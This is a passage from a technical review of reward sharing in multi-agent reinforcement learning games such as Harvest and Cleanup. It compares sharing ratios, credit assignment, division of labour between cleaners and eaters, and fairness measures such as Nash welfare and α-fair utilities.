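Guo and colleagues train the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. They use its independent form, in which each agent chooses actions and predicts its return from its own observations alone. With individual reward, groups collected between 67 and 71 apples on the Harvest maps and none in Cleanup. With common reward, the paper's name for a team reward, they collected between 338 and 420 in Harvest and 970 in Cleanup. The team-reward groups also kept more of the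 stock alive on the Harvest maps, leaving about 18 to 24 apples standing on average, while the individual-reward groups left fewer than two.

### Measuring the degree of sharing

To fill in the range between these two extremes, each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i then trains on

Uᵢ = s rᵢ + ((1 − s) / (n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

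The sharing ratio, written ρ here, is what a partner's reward is worth to an agent relative to its own:

ρ = (1 − s) / (s(n − 1)).

Multiplying out gives ρs(n − 1) = 1 − s, and so

s = 1 / (1 + ρ(n − 1)).

In a group of seven, a ratio of 0.5 gives s = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 6) = 0.25. The agent keeps a quarter of the reward from each apple it eats and gives an eighth to each of its six partners, or three quarters in total. In a group of two, it would keep two thirds at the same ratio.

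The ratio plays the same role as η in the experiment by Jaques and colleagues, where the best value of η was 0.85. However, adding η times the others' rewards makes the training signal larger as η grows, while an exchange moves reward between agents without changing the total.

### The sweep

The table gives the group's average return at each ratio, with the standard deviation across training runs.

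| | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share an agent keeps | 100% | 40% | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| Cleanup | 0 ± 0 | 1260 ± 87 | 1780 ± 340 | 1310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Harvest Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |

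The exact position of the Cleanup peak is uncertain because results at ratios of 0.5 and 0.75 vary widely between runs. The disadvantage of full sharing is much clearer. Even at a ratio of 0.25, where results vary little, groups collected 30% more than with full sharing.

Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest ratio that reached 95% of the best return in each game. This was 0.5 in Cleanup, 0.75 on Harvest's Closed and Partnership maps, and 1 on its Open map. They conclude that Harvest Open requires a common reward, but groups with a ratio of 0.75 averaged 393 apples there, just short of the 399 cut-off and well within the spread. The evidence is firmer that a ratio of 0.25 had almost no benefit on the Open map, although it nearly tripled the selfish return on the Closed map.

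### Why the open map needs so much sharing

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the Harvest maps to restraint being harder when no walls divide the apples. The earlier example of the last apple in a patch shows how this could work. If leaving the apple lets k more grow, and each of the seven agents is equally likely to eat any of them, leaving it is worth as much to the agent as eating k(1 + 6ρ)/7 apples itself. At a ratio of 0.25, leaving the apple is worthwhile only if at least three more will grow, while at 0.5 or 0.75, two are enough.

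Now suppose that somebody else eats the apple first with probability q. Leaving it is then worth

(1 − q)k(1 + 6ρ)/7 + qρ.

With k = 2 and a ratio of 0.5, this falls below 1, the value of eating the apple at once, when q exceeds 22%. At a ratio of 0.75, the limit is 70%. A full team reward has no such limit, as the earlier example showed.

On an open map, any of the other six agents can walk up to a patch, so the risk of losing the apple is high. Walls and doorways should reduce that risk. The sweep fits this pattern. A sharing ratio of 0.5 achieved 92% of the full-sharing return on the Closed map, 85% on the Partnership map and 67% on the Open map.

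### Why full sharing falls short in Cleanup

Agents have an incentive to clean at a lower ratio. If an agent misses one apple by cleaning and this gives its partners m extra apples, the agent gains from cleaning when ρm is greater than 1. Its partners must therefore gain more than four apples at a ratio of 0.25, and more than two at 0.5. Groups at 0.25 collected 1260 apples, so cleaning evidently produces enough apples for agents to do it even when they give others' rewards little weight.

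A stronger shared interest should not harm the agents' incentives. The agents that collected 970 failed to learn a policy that was better for them, since their own training reward would have been 84% higher if they had behaved like those that collected 1780.

Guo and colleagues hypothesize that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier, and they also mention lazy agents. A rough calculation shows how quickly credit assignment gets harder as the ratio ρ rises. If the seven agents' rewards varied independently and by equal amounts, the partners would account for 6ρ² / (1 + 6ρ²) of the variation in an agent's training signal, which is 27% at a ratio of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 86% at 1. An agent learning to pick apples would have to detect the effect of its own actions in the remaining variation.

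An agent cleaning the river eats nothing while it works, so its partners' apples are its only evidence that cleaning helps. A higher sharing ratio amplifies both the useful part of that evidence and the noise. Partial sharing should therefore help agents more in learning to pick apples than in learning to clean.

Laziness under a full team reward would also be a failure of learning, because an idle agent that could add to the total would raise its own reward by doing so. But while it is still exploring, it may get in its partners' way and lower everyone's reward, and may therefore learn to keep still.

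The size of the reward signal could also matter. Guo and colleagues say that common reward is typically the total payoff, but their exchange formula gives each agent a seventh of the total at a ratio of 1. If the common-reward runs used the total, their signal was seven times as large as the formula gives, and settings that worked for the other ratios may have worked poorly for those runs. This would not explain the drop between ratios of 0.5 and 0.75, but the spreads make that drop uncertain.

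### Too many cleaners

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) gave each of six PPO agents in Cleanup a "credo", a set of weights on its own reward, the mean reward of its two-agent team and the mean reward of the whole group. With all the weight on the group, the average return was 230.3 per agent. Moving a fifth of the weight to the agent's own reward raised this to 305.5, a gain of 33%.

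With those weights, an agent receives 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.333 for an apple it collects and 0.8/6 = 0.133 for one a partner collects, which is a sharing ratio of 0.4. The *SocialJax* sweep, which used a different implementation and one more agent, had its best result at a nearby ratio, 0.5.

In the credo experiment, the most common outcome under full sharing was four cleaners and two pickers. With slight self-interest, it was two cleaners and four pickers. The surplus cleaners under full sharing worked at the river, so they were not lazy in the usual sense, but too few agents were picking apples. Radke and colleagues argue that the cleaners received so much reward from the two pickers that they had little reason to try picking. A small private reward for eating an apple was enough to get two of them to switch. The researchers suspect that credit assignment is the cause, but they did not test this.

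Restricting who shares with whom had a similar effect. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided six agents into teams that shared rewards fully with teammates and not at all with other agents. Two teams of three and three teams of two both collected more than a single team of six, again usually with two cleaners and four pickers. With three teams of two, one team typically left the cleaning to the others. The study's high equality scores are a poor guide to who ate the apples, because the researchers calculated them after teammates had pooled their rewards.

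### Does credit assignment get worse in larger teams?

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, examined credit assignment more directly. They proved that when every agent receives the team's mean reward, the reward varies less as the team grows, and the information that actions carry about the reward tends to zero. This result applies to the limit of very large teams, so it does not establish whether seven agents are already too many.

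In the Cleanup runs, the mean reward was highest with two or four agents and tended to fall in teams larger than four. In a team of four, two agents cleaned different halves of the river. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to work on the same stretch, so having a third cleaner added few apples. The policies also became more random as teams grew, which suggests that the agents were less able to distinguish which actions led to reward.

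The fall in mean reward is weak evidence by itself. The environment stayed the same as the team grew, so more agents shared one orchard, and the average could have fallen even with perfect coordination. The duplicated cleaning is stronger evidence, because a larger group could avoid that mistake.

In a toy game in the same paper, agents move between four locations, and visiting one makes a reward available at another. To account for group size, Radke and colleagues compared each team's reward with the best that a team of its size could achieve. A lone agent reached 25.2% of its optimum and a pair reached 66.5%. In larger teams, agents learned nearly the same value for every action, as would be expected if they could no longer tell which action caused a reward.

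### How much self-interest a game can tolerate

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, asked how little sharing is enough. They define a game's self-interest level, s*, as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate whatever the others do. In the laboratory public-goods game described earlier, a contributed token costs the player 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the four players. If the player keeps s of its own payoff and shares the rest, contributing changes its reward by

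s(−1 + 0.4) + (1 − s) × 0.4 = 0.4 − s.

Contributing therefore pays as long as the player keeps less than 40%, which corresponds to a sharing ratio just above 0.5.

Harvest and Cleanup are too complex for such a calculation, so the researchers estimated s* by training. They trained PPO agents without sharing, starting with one player and adding more until there were seven, then lowered s in steps and continued training. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because sharing has to change habits the agents have already formed. The researchers estimated s* to be between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup.

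The highest Cleanup return came at s = 0.25, which in a group of seven is a ratio of 0.5, the same value as in *SocialJax*. But the peak was much flatter. At a ratio of 0.75, the average return was 4313, only 6.5% below the peak of 4613, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *SocialJax*, the corresponding drop was 26%. (The totals are larger here partly because episodes last 2000 steps.)

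The agents' starting skills may explain part of this difference. Willis and colleagues began the Cleanup curriculum with an agent that already knew how to clean and pick apples. Even without sharing, three of the seven agents in a recorded run cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back when growth stopped. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and ate nothing. The *SocialJax* agents had to discover cleaning under whatever reward they were given, so their score of zero under selfish reward probably reflects both a failure to discover cleaning and an incentive to free ride.

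The Harvest results differ more. Willis and colleagues found that a ratio of 0.4 was enough for all five runs to recover from collapse, with an average of 540 apples, and that more sharing brought no further gain. On Harvest Open in *SocialJax*, groups gained a lot when sharing rose from 0.5 to 0.75. The amount of sharing that appears necessary therefore depends on how the agents were trained as well as on the rules.

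Full alignment did not produce efficient harvesting in this study either. One agent alone on the map collected more apples than any group of seven, with or without sharing. The researchers point out that a group with a team reward would do better if one member followed the single-agent policy and the other six waited in an empty corner, but none of the groups learned to do this.

### How to test the explanation

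These results make credit assignment a plausible explanation for the Cleanup shortfall, but lowering the ratio changes both the agents' incentives and how clearly the reward reflects each agent's contribution. A cleaner test would keep the full team reward and improve only the information about contributions. In a simulation, researchers can save the state of a game, run it once with the agent acting normally and once with it standing still, and reward the agent for the difference in the group's total. The agent would still gain only by increasing that total. If groups trained this way collected about 1780 apples, poor credit assignment would account for most of the gap.

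Another experiment could take groups trained at a ratio of 0.5 and switch them to a full team reward. If they kept their return, the problem would be discovering a good division of labour. If their return fell towards 970, the team signal would be too weak or noisy to maintain one.

To look for lazy agents, researchers could replace each member of a trained group in turn with a motionless agent and measure how far the total return falls. If it doesn't fall, the replaced member is lazy or redundant, and researchers could tell which from a record of its cleaning and eating.

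### One signal for an organisation of language models

Recent work with language models shows that a group can learn from a shared signal without any estimate of what each agent contributed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as an organisation in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents share one network and communicate through a message board. After each attempt at a task, the training method compares the organisation's total reward with the average for a group of 16 attempts, then gives the same credit or blame to every piece of text the agents wrote.

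Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The average covers single-agent runs and organisations of different sizes. Organisations also learned new ways to divide work, with more lead engineers and more agents checking others' results. Zarov and colleagues note that earlier studies found that, in fully cooperative games, PPO agents with only a team reward could match methods designed for credit assignment.

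This is evidence that a group of nine can use a shared signal. It does not show that sharing fully is the best choice, because the experiment did not test partial sharing or individual credit. The agents' problem was also easier than Cleanup in some respects, since they started from a pretrained model that could already do much of the work and no agent had apples of its own to give up.

The method needed large batches of attempts to average out the noise, and Zarov and colleagues doubt that it would scale by itself to hundreds of agents. Larger batches could also provide another test for Cleanup. If noisy credit causes the shortfall, they should narrow the gap between full and partial sharing.

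### Other algorithms and shared networks

Guo and colleagues also tried two algorithms that use information from the whole group during training. In MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, the part of the network that predicts the return sees every agent's observations. In VDN (value decomposition networks), each agent learns a value for its own actions, and training adjusts these so that their sum predicts the team's return:

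Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q₇.

MAPPO did well in Cleanup but learned less steadily than independent PPO, and it fell behind the common-reward agents on Harvest Partnership. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from all agents' observations at once. Another possible cause is that MAPPO had very little experience to learn from in each update, which would make updates noisy with any algorithm. In the published settings for Cleanup, it collected 400 game steps before each update (100 from each of four games), while independent PPO collected 256,000 (1000 from each of 256).

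VDN beat selfish PPO on all three Harvest maps but did poorly in harder games. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to VDN's simple sum of the agents' values, which cannot represent cases where the value of one agent's action depends on another's. Cleaning is one of these cases because it is worth little if nobody picks the apples or if enough agents are already cleaning. VDN's weakness is therefore not strong evidence against the credit-assignment hypothesis, even though VDN was designed to divide a team's reward among its members.

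Whether another objective yields a higher return than the team reward can also depend on the game. Agents with a social value orientation of 90° collected more apples than the common-reward groups in Cleanup (1411) but fewer in Harvest Open (255).

In the main PPO runs, all seven agents shared one network. This speeds up training but might push agents towards identical behaviour, so the researchers repeated the comparison of individual and common reward with a separate network for each agent. The learning curves were almost the same as with the shared network. Agents with identical networks can still do different jobs because they see different parts of the map, but a shared network must learn a policy that works for every agent. The team-reward agents in Melting Pot had separate networks, so they did not have to meet this requirement during training.

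### The conflict over Harvest Closed

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues found that selfish learners collected far more than team-reward learners on Harvest Closed with all three algorithms they used. Guo and colleagues found the opposite, also by a wide margin. The regrowth rule doesn't explain the disagreement, since apples regrow at the same rates in both versions, but many other things differ.

| | Melting Pot, 2021 | *SocialJax* |
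|---|---|---|
| Selfish return per agent | 50.6 to 99.4 | 10 |
| Team-reward return per agent | 16.8 to 27.6 | 48 |
| Number of agents | 16 | 7 |
| Effect of a beam hit | Target leaves the game for a time | Target respawns |
| Observations | Pixel images | Grid of object codes |
| Algorithms | A3C, OPRE, V-MPO | PPO |
| Networks | One per agent | Mostly one for all agents |

The maps also differ in layout, although both have rooms with a single entrance. Training lasted a billion steps per agent in Melting Pot and 300 million steps in the published *SocialJax* settings for Cleanup.

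Both halves of the comparison changed. In *SocialJax*, selfish groups collected almost the same total on all three Harvest maps, so the walls gave them no advantage. They apparently never learned to keep others out of a room and harvest it sparingly, which is how selfish agents in Melting Pot could succeed. The beam may be one reason. If a player who is hit reappears at once elsewhere on the map, the guard gets less time alone with the apples than if the hit removed that player for a while. Shorter training may also have ended before territorial behaviour developed, since selfish agents in the 2017 experiments recovered only after a long collapse. The shared network is a less likely cause, because separate networks gave nearly identical learning curves.

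The team-reward agents may have done better in *SocialJax* than in Melting Pot because each had six partners instead of fifteen. By the rough calculation used for Cleanup, partners account for 86% of the variation in the team signal in a group of seven and 94% in a group of sixteen. PPO may also have suited the task better than the three algorithms used in Melting Pot.

None of these explanations has been tested, and the cause of the conflict is unknown. Guo and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of Melting Pot 2.0, partly because the code for its main algorithms is not public. The most informative next step would be to train PPO agents on one of the two maps, changing the number of agents, the beam and the length of training one at a time.

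## Who cleans and who eats: a five-agent Cleanup study, 2026

In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues measured how many apples each agent ate and how much it cleaned the river in groups of five. Totals like those in the *SocialJax* sweep don't show this. In their most productive groups, two agents did almost all the cleaning and the poorest agent ate nothing. Another kind of group collected about 12% fewer apples but divided the apples and the work far more evenly.

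### The design

Each agent learned with independent PPO and had its own networks. The map was 25 by 18 squares. Each episode lasted 1000 steps, and training lasted 5 million steps. In the main runs, every agent could see the whole map.

For each kind of learner, the researchers tried a range of settings on three random seeds and scored each setting by its mean result minus the standard deviation, which favours settings that work consistently. They then trained the learner from scratch with the best setting on eight new seeds and reported only those runs, so that luck on the first three seeds could not inflate the reported results.

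They made this choice twice, once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. The results below use the settings chosen by collective return unless otherwise noted. Three seeds are still only a rough guide to which setting is best. For one kind of learner, agents with the setting chosen by Nash welfare collected 1,710 apples on the new seeds, while those with the setting chosen by collective return collected 1,405.

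### Nash welfare and the lowest agent return

The lowest agent return is the average return of the worst-off agent. Nash welfare takes every agent into account. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues calculate it as

NW = [ Πᵢ (1 + max(Rᵢ, 0)) ]^(1/N) − 1,

which is a geometric mean of the returns. Adding 1 to each return keeps a single zero from wiping out the whole product. The examples below all have five agents and 300 apples.

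| Returns | Lowest agent return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70, 20 | 20 | 55 |
| 75, 75, 75, 75, 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | 0 | 15 |

The lowest return is the same for the last two groups, but Nash welfare is twice as high when only one agent gets nothing. Nash welfare also rises with the total return, so a productive group with some inequality can score higher than an equal group that collects little.

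Mohamed and colleagues averaged each agent's return over the last 20,000 steps of training before calculating either measure. Two agents that swap roles between episodes therefore both have positive returns, so a return of zero suggests that an agent's role was fixed.

### How close the benevolent learner is to a team reward

One of the learners sees its partners' true rewards and simply wants them to be high. Its training reward is

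uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) + w × (average of eⱼ(t) over the other agents),

where w is a weight and eⱼ is a running total of agent j's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

If λ is zero, there is no smoothing and eⱼ is the reward at the current step. Setting w to N − 1 then cancels the averaging, so the agent receives the sum of everyone's rewards. In a group of five, the benevolent learner with a weight of 4 and no smoothing is exactly a team-reward learner.

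With smoothing, a partner's apple keeps adding to the agent's reward for many steps after the partner eats it. Adding up these contributions, with the usual discounting, gives the sharing ratio:

ρ = w / ((N − 1)(1 − γ²λ)).

(This ignores apples eaten near the end of an episode, which have less time to count.) A weight well below N − 1 could therefore still be a team reward. However, the researchers used γ = 0.99, which limits the multiplier to about 50 even if rewards fade as slowly as possible. They selected weights of 0.01 for groups of three and 0.03 for groups of seven, so the sharing ratio is at most 0.25 in both. A weight in the same range would give at most 0.38 in a group of five.

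The benevolent groups are thus better evidence about partial sharing than about a full team reward, under which a cleaner would have even less reason to eat.

### Eaters and cleaners

The table gives the main results for five agents, with 95% confidence intervals for the total.

| Learner | Collective return | Lowest agent return | Nash welfare | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
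| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 5 | 37 | |
| Benevolent, sees rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 70 | 96% |
| Benevolent, estimates rewards | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 | 214 | 89% |
| Inequity-averse, sees rewards | 964 ± 107 | 96 | 178 | |
| Inequity-averse, estimates rewards | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 | 270 | 51% |

In the benevolent groups that saw true rewards, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the poorest ate nothing throughout training. In 2018, Jaques and colleagues had also found agents without any reward. In this study, such agents were cleaning rather than idling.

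If four agents split 1,530 apples equally and the fifth got none, Nash welfare would be about 116, and it would fall to about 41 if only three agents shared them. The actual figure of 70 fits groups in which one or two agents ate almost nothing.

A cleaner in such a group may have no better option. Suppose its training reward counts a partner's apple as a quarter of its own, and four partners share 1,530 apples equally. The cleaner's reward is then about 380 and each eater's about 670, so the cleaner would earn more as an eater. But if it leaves the river and the eaters never clean, apples stop growing and every agent's reward falls. Whichever agents start cleaning early in training can therefore remain cleaners. In the runs, the poorest agent's return levelled off within the first 2 million steps and did not rise afterwards.

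Most of the other learners divided the work similarly. Mohamed and colleagues compared nine kinds of learner, and in eight of them the two poorest agents did 71% to 100% of the cleaning.

### The groups that shared the work

The exception was an inequity-averse learner that estimated its partners' rewards from its own experience. It loses reward for being ahead of the others, so it has an incentive to clean once it has eaten a lot.

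Each of the five agents in these groups ate about a fifth of the apples. The two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. The group's Nash welfare of 270 was almost the same as its average return, which is only possible when returns are nearly equal.

The collective return was 12% lower than that of the benevolent groups, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be zero or considerably larger than 12%. The groups differed much more clearly in how they divided their apples.

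Estimated rewards worked better than true ones for inequity-averse agents. The learner that estimated rewards also had a look-ahead, which added the future reward it would expect in the other agent's position. Without the look-ahead, a cleaner appears far behind even though apples are about to grow for it, and the others stop eating because they are penalized for being too far ahead. Adding the look-ahead doubled the return of the groups that estimated rewards, so it probably explains their advantage better than the estimates do. Benevolent agents that simply added the same kind of estimates to their reward still split into eaters and cleaners.

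The second benevolent learner in the table used its estimates to give more weight to actions that were followed by good outcomes for its partners, without changing its own reward. This raised the poorest agent's return to 83, but two agents still did most of the cleaning.

Across the 108 settings tested with five agents, collective return and Nash welfare rose together up to a return of about 1,000 apples. Above that, some settings improved both measures, while in others the group collected more apples but some agents got very little. A group that collects almost nothing can improve on both measures at once, so choosing between them becomes necessary only when the group already cooperates fairly well.

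### Three agents and seven

Sharing the work looks much more expensive in groups of other sizes. The table compares the benevolent learner that sees true rewards with the inequity-averse learner that estimates them and looks ahead. (For seven agents, the inequity-averse setting is the one chosen by Nash welfare.)

| Agents | Benevolent: total | Benevolent: lowest | Inequity-averse: total | Inequity-averse: lowest | Difference in total |
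|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 664 | 160 | −34% |
| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 1,353 | 252 | −12% |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 1,006 | 100 | −61% |

At least one agent in the benevolent groups ate no apples at every group size. With seven agents, four ate between 541 and 568 apples each, a fifth ate 401, and the other two ate none. The inequity-averse group of seven collected fewer apples in total than the inequity-averse group of five.

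A 12% loss might be acceptable in exchange for equal shares, but a 61% loss is harder to accept. With three agents, inequity-averse learners that saw true rewards did better than those in the table, collecting 820 apples in total, with 216 for the poorest agent. No single method gave the best compromise at every group size.

### When agents see only part of the map

The even split also depended on the agents seeing the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the experiment with new settings and 7 million steps of training, limiting each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window around it. They also tested agents with a memory of earlier observations.

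| Learner | Full view | Partial view | Partial view with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, sees rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Benevolent, estimates rewards | 1,286 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates rewards | 1,353 | 0 | about 400 |

The benevolent groups that saw true rewards still left their poorest agent with nothing. They collected more than they did with a full view, perhaps because they trained for longer, so 1,530 may not be the most such a group can reach.

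The inequity-averse groups collapsed because of the look-ahead. The agents still estimated one another's rewards accurately, but an agent now had to judge a partner's prospects from a small window onto a different part of the map. Errors in that judgement made the agent seem ahead when it wasn't. Adding the look-ahead to agents that saw true rewards also cut their return from 573 to zero.

With memory, the benevolent groups that estimated rewards had the highest Nash welfare, 224.

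### One rich agent in Harvest

Harvest has no unpaid job like cleaning, yet the benevolent learner produced even greater inequality there. Groups of seven played with the fining beam.

| Learner | Collective return | Lowest agent return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Benevolent, sees rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Benevolent, estimates rewards | 416 | 8.5 | 36 |
| Own reward only, rescaled | 302 | 31 | 42 |

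In the benevolent groups that saw true rewards, one agent collected about 560 of the 657 apples. The other six collected fewer than 100 between them, while six average members of a selfish group would have collected about 180. The group's total was triple that of a selfish group, but most members were worse off than if everyone had been selfish.

This outcome may be close to the one that maximises the group's total, since a lone agent outperformed every group of seven in Willis and colleagues' Harvest runs. The Melting Pot results differed: groups on Harvest Open often did as well with copies of one agent as with their normal members. The maps, algorithms and rewards all differed, so monopoly is not inevitable when agents are rewarded for each other's apples.

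Mohamed and colleagues warn against reading high Nash welfare in Harvest as a sign that agents care about one another. The highest score came from a control in which each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, with the reward scaled differently. Selfish agents also score reasonably well because they all eat about the same small amount, so a good score in this game may reflect an equal failure to protect the stock.

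### Do fixed roles produce more apples?

The strongest practical reason for fixed roles in Cleanup is the distance between the river and the orchard. If the walk takes 15 steps, an agent that changes jobs every 150 steps loses a tenth of its time. But agents that changed jobs only between episodes would lose no extra time, because they have to walk to their places at the start of each episode anyway. The distance may therefore justify keeping one job throughout an episode, but not keeping the same job in every episode.

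Taking turns requires agents to know whose turn it is. Mohamed and colleagues tried to encourage turn-taking in a simpler game, Escape Room, where several agents must pull a lever, and lose reward for doing so, before the others can leave. They reduced the rewards of agents that had earned more than the rest in previous episodes. The agents then shared the loss, but the groups earned only about three quarters of the best possible total because too many or too few agents often pulled at once. The same method brought no clear improvement in Cleanup.

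A central program can avoid this problem. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, language models wrote programs that each controlled all ten agents in a version of Cleanup where an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam. Programs written to maximize the total return gave some agents permanent cleaning jobs. Most programs written to maximize the worst-off agent's return rotated the jobs by agent number and time step.

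| Model writing the program | Aim | Points per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

Rotation reduced the total by only about 1% with Gemini, while pursuing fairness reduced it by 18% with Sonnet. The paper attributes Sonnet's loss to its greater difficulty in programming complex coordination. The best rotation can evidently be nearly as productive as fixed roles, but it may be hard to find, particularly for agents that learn separately and can't follow a common timetable.

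Specialists produce less in some conditions. Wei and colleagues compared two-agent teams in the version of Cleanup with an unreliable cleaning beam. Pairs that specialized under a team reward cleaned almost as much in total as pairs that shared the work, but collected 38% fewer apples per unit of cleaning. A single cleaner, even working constantly, may have been unable to keep pollution low enough for apples to grow quickly.

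Human players also took turns in a 2025 study by Hughes and colleagues, and groups of five collected more when they relied more on turn-taking. The same was true of learning agents that cared about their reputation. The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easy to learn because a cleaner leaving the river is a visible sign that someone else needs to go. However, groups that took turns more also tended to clean more, and the experiment did not compare them with groups assigned permanent cleaners.

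Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, offer a more general way to predict when specialists are useful. They estimate how much faster a second agent would make a task if both agents did every part of it. Suppose a task has two equally long parts. If both agents can work on either part at once, the second agent doubles the speed. If only one agent at a time can do the first part, the speed rises by a factor of

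1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33.

Specialists become more attractive as this number falls, because agents that all do the same thing get in each other's way. Cleanup's river and orchard usually have room for several agents, which favours generalists, but the formula does not account for any loss from changing jobs.

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the idea in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share all rewards. In larger environments, agents tended to specialize even where generalists should have been faster. Specialization among learning agents is therefore weak evidence that their roles are efficient.

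Agents in Cleanup also don't necessarily take the roles that suit them. In another experiment, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of the five agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. The group could have raised its total points by letting those two eat while others cleaned. None of the learners did this reliably, and the two agents ate about as many apples as the others.

### One owner or several

If one company owns all the agents and collects their apples, it has little reason to care which agent picked them. A cleaner with a return of zero is then like a factory department that has costs but no sales. With seven agents, the owner would much prefer the benevolent group's 2,609 apples to the inequity-averse group's 1,006.

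The division matters when the agents act for different people. Leibo and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from competing manufacturers sharing a road. A customer whose car always gave way would not be satisfied with shorter average journey times.

In the 2026 paper *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues put five different language models into one group, each controlling one agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the cleaning, while two of the others almost stopped cleaning. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model group except the all-Claude one. But Claude's own return was far lower than in the all-Claude group, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Someone who owned all five models would have reason to be pleased with the group's total. If five people had each sent one model, however, the person who sent Claude would have received a lower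 return while Claude's cleaning provided apples for the others.

Guo and colleagues also show why a count of cleaners is not enough to identify useful specialization. They measured the effective number of cleaners as

1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. This gives 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one does everything. In groups made up of a single model, the number usually fell as the agents gained experience. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept both their total cleaning and their returns high, which fits a division of labour. In several other groups the total amount of cleaning fell too, and returns fell with it, because agents were free riding.

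Even with several owners, fixed roles need not be unfair, because the eaters could compensate the cleaners. If the benevolent group of seven divided its apples equally after each episode, every agent would have about 373, compared with an average of 144 in the inequity-averse group. Everyone could be better off with two full-time cleaners, provided the eaters actually compensated them.

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, studied such payments in a simpler model. Self-interested individuals repeatedly choose a role and learn which one earns the most. After each choice, they reward or punish one another according to their roles, using rules that the whole group follows. The researchers changed these rules at random and kept changes that raised the group's average payoff without making the rules too complicated.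 The resulting rules rewarded individuals for taking necessary roles that earned little by themselves, and groups using them did better than groups of purely selfish or purely altruistic individuals. However, the model assumes that nobody can refuse to pay.

### If a cleaner drops out

A single owner still has reason to worry about fixed roles, because the group may depend on one or two agents. If two cleaners are essential and each has a 5% chance of breaking down in an episode, the group will lose at least one of them in almost 10% of episodes. Losing one agent is less serious in a group that shares the work, since the other four already know how to clean.

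The eaters in a specialized group may be unable to take over the cleaning, even with a strong incentive, because they have had little recent practice at it. Full-time cleaners likewise get little practice at collecting apples, and Mohamed and colleagues had to allow for this when training agents to predict rewards. They stored each agent's past rewarded experiences and kept training on them, because an agent that only cleaned could otherwise forget how much reward an apple gives.

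Where specialists are essential, Leibo and colleagues recommend having spare agents for each job. The group collects fewer apples if spare cleaners spend time at a river that is already clean. A less wasteful option might be to remove a random agent during some training episodes, so that the eaters occasionally have to clean and learn to notice when nobody else is cleaning.

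## Team objectives that count how rewards are divided, 2025–2026

Under a team reward, an apple counts the same whoever eats it, so a group can score well while its cleaners get none. Several researchers have trained agents on objectives that also count how the apples are divided. These groups usually shared more equally than groups trained only on the sum of rewards, and they collected about as many apples, sometimes more. This was possible partly because the sum-trained groups were often far from their largest possible total.

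### A scale from the sum to the worst-off agent

Network engineers deal with a similar problem when they divide bandwidth among users. They use a family of functions called α-fair utilities, which turn a return x into a score:

U(x) = x^(1 − α) / (1 − α) if α is not 1, and U(x) = ln x if α = 1.

A group's objective is the sum of its members' scores. With α = 0, this is the ordinary total. With α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms, which ranks groups in the same order as Nash welfare, apart from small constants. As α gets very large, the ranking comes to depend only on the worst-off agent.

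The setting α controls how quickly extra apples lose value as an agent gets richer. One more apple for an agent with 10 is worth (120/10)^α times as much as one more for an agent with 120. That ratio is 1 at α = 0, about 3.5 at α = 0.5, 12 at α = 1 and about 42 at α = 1.5.

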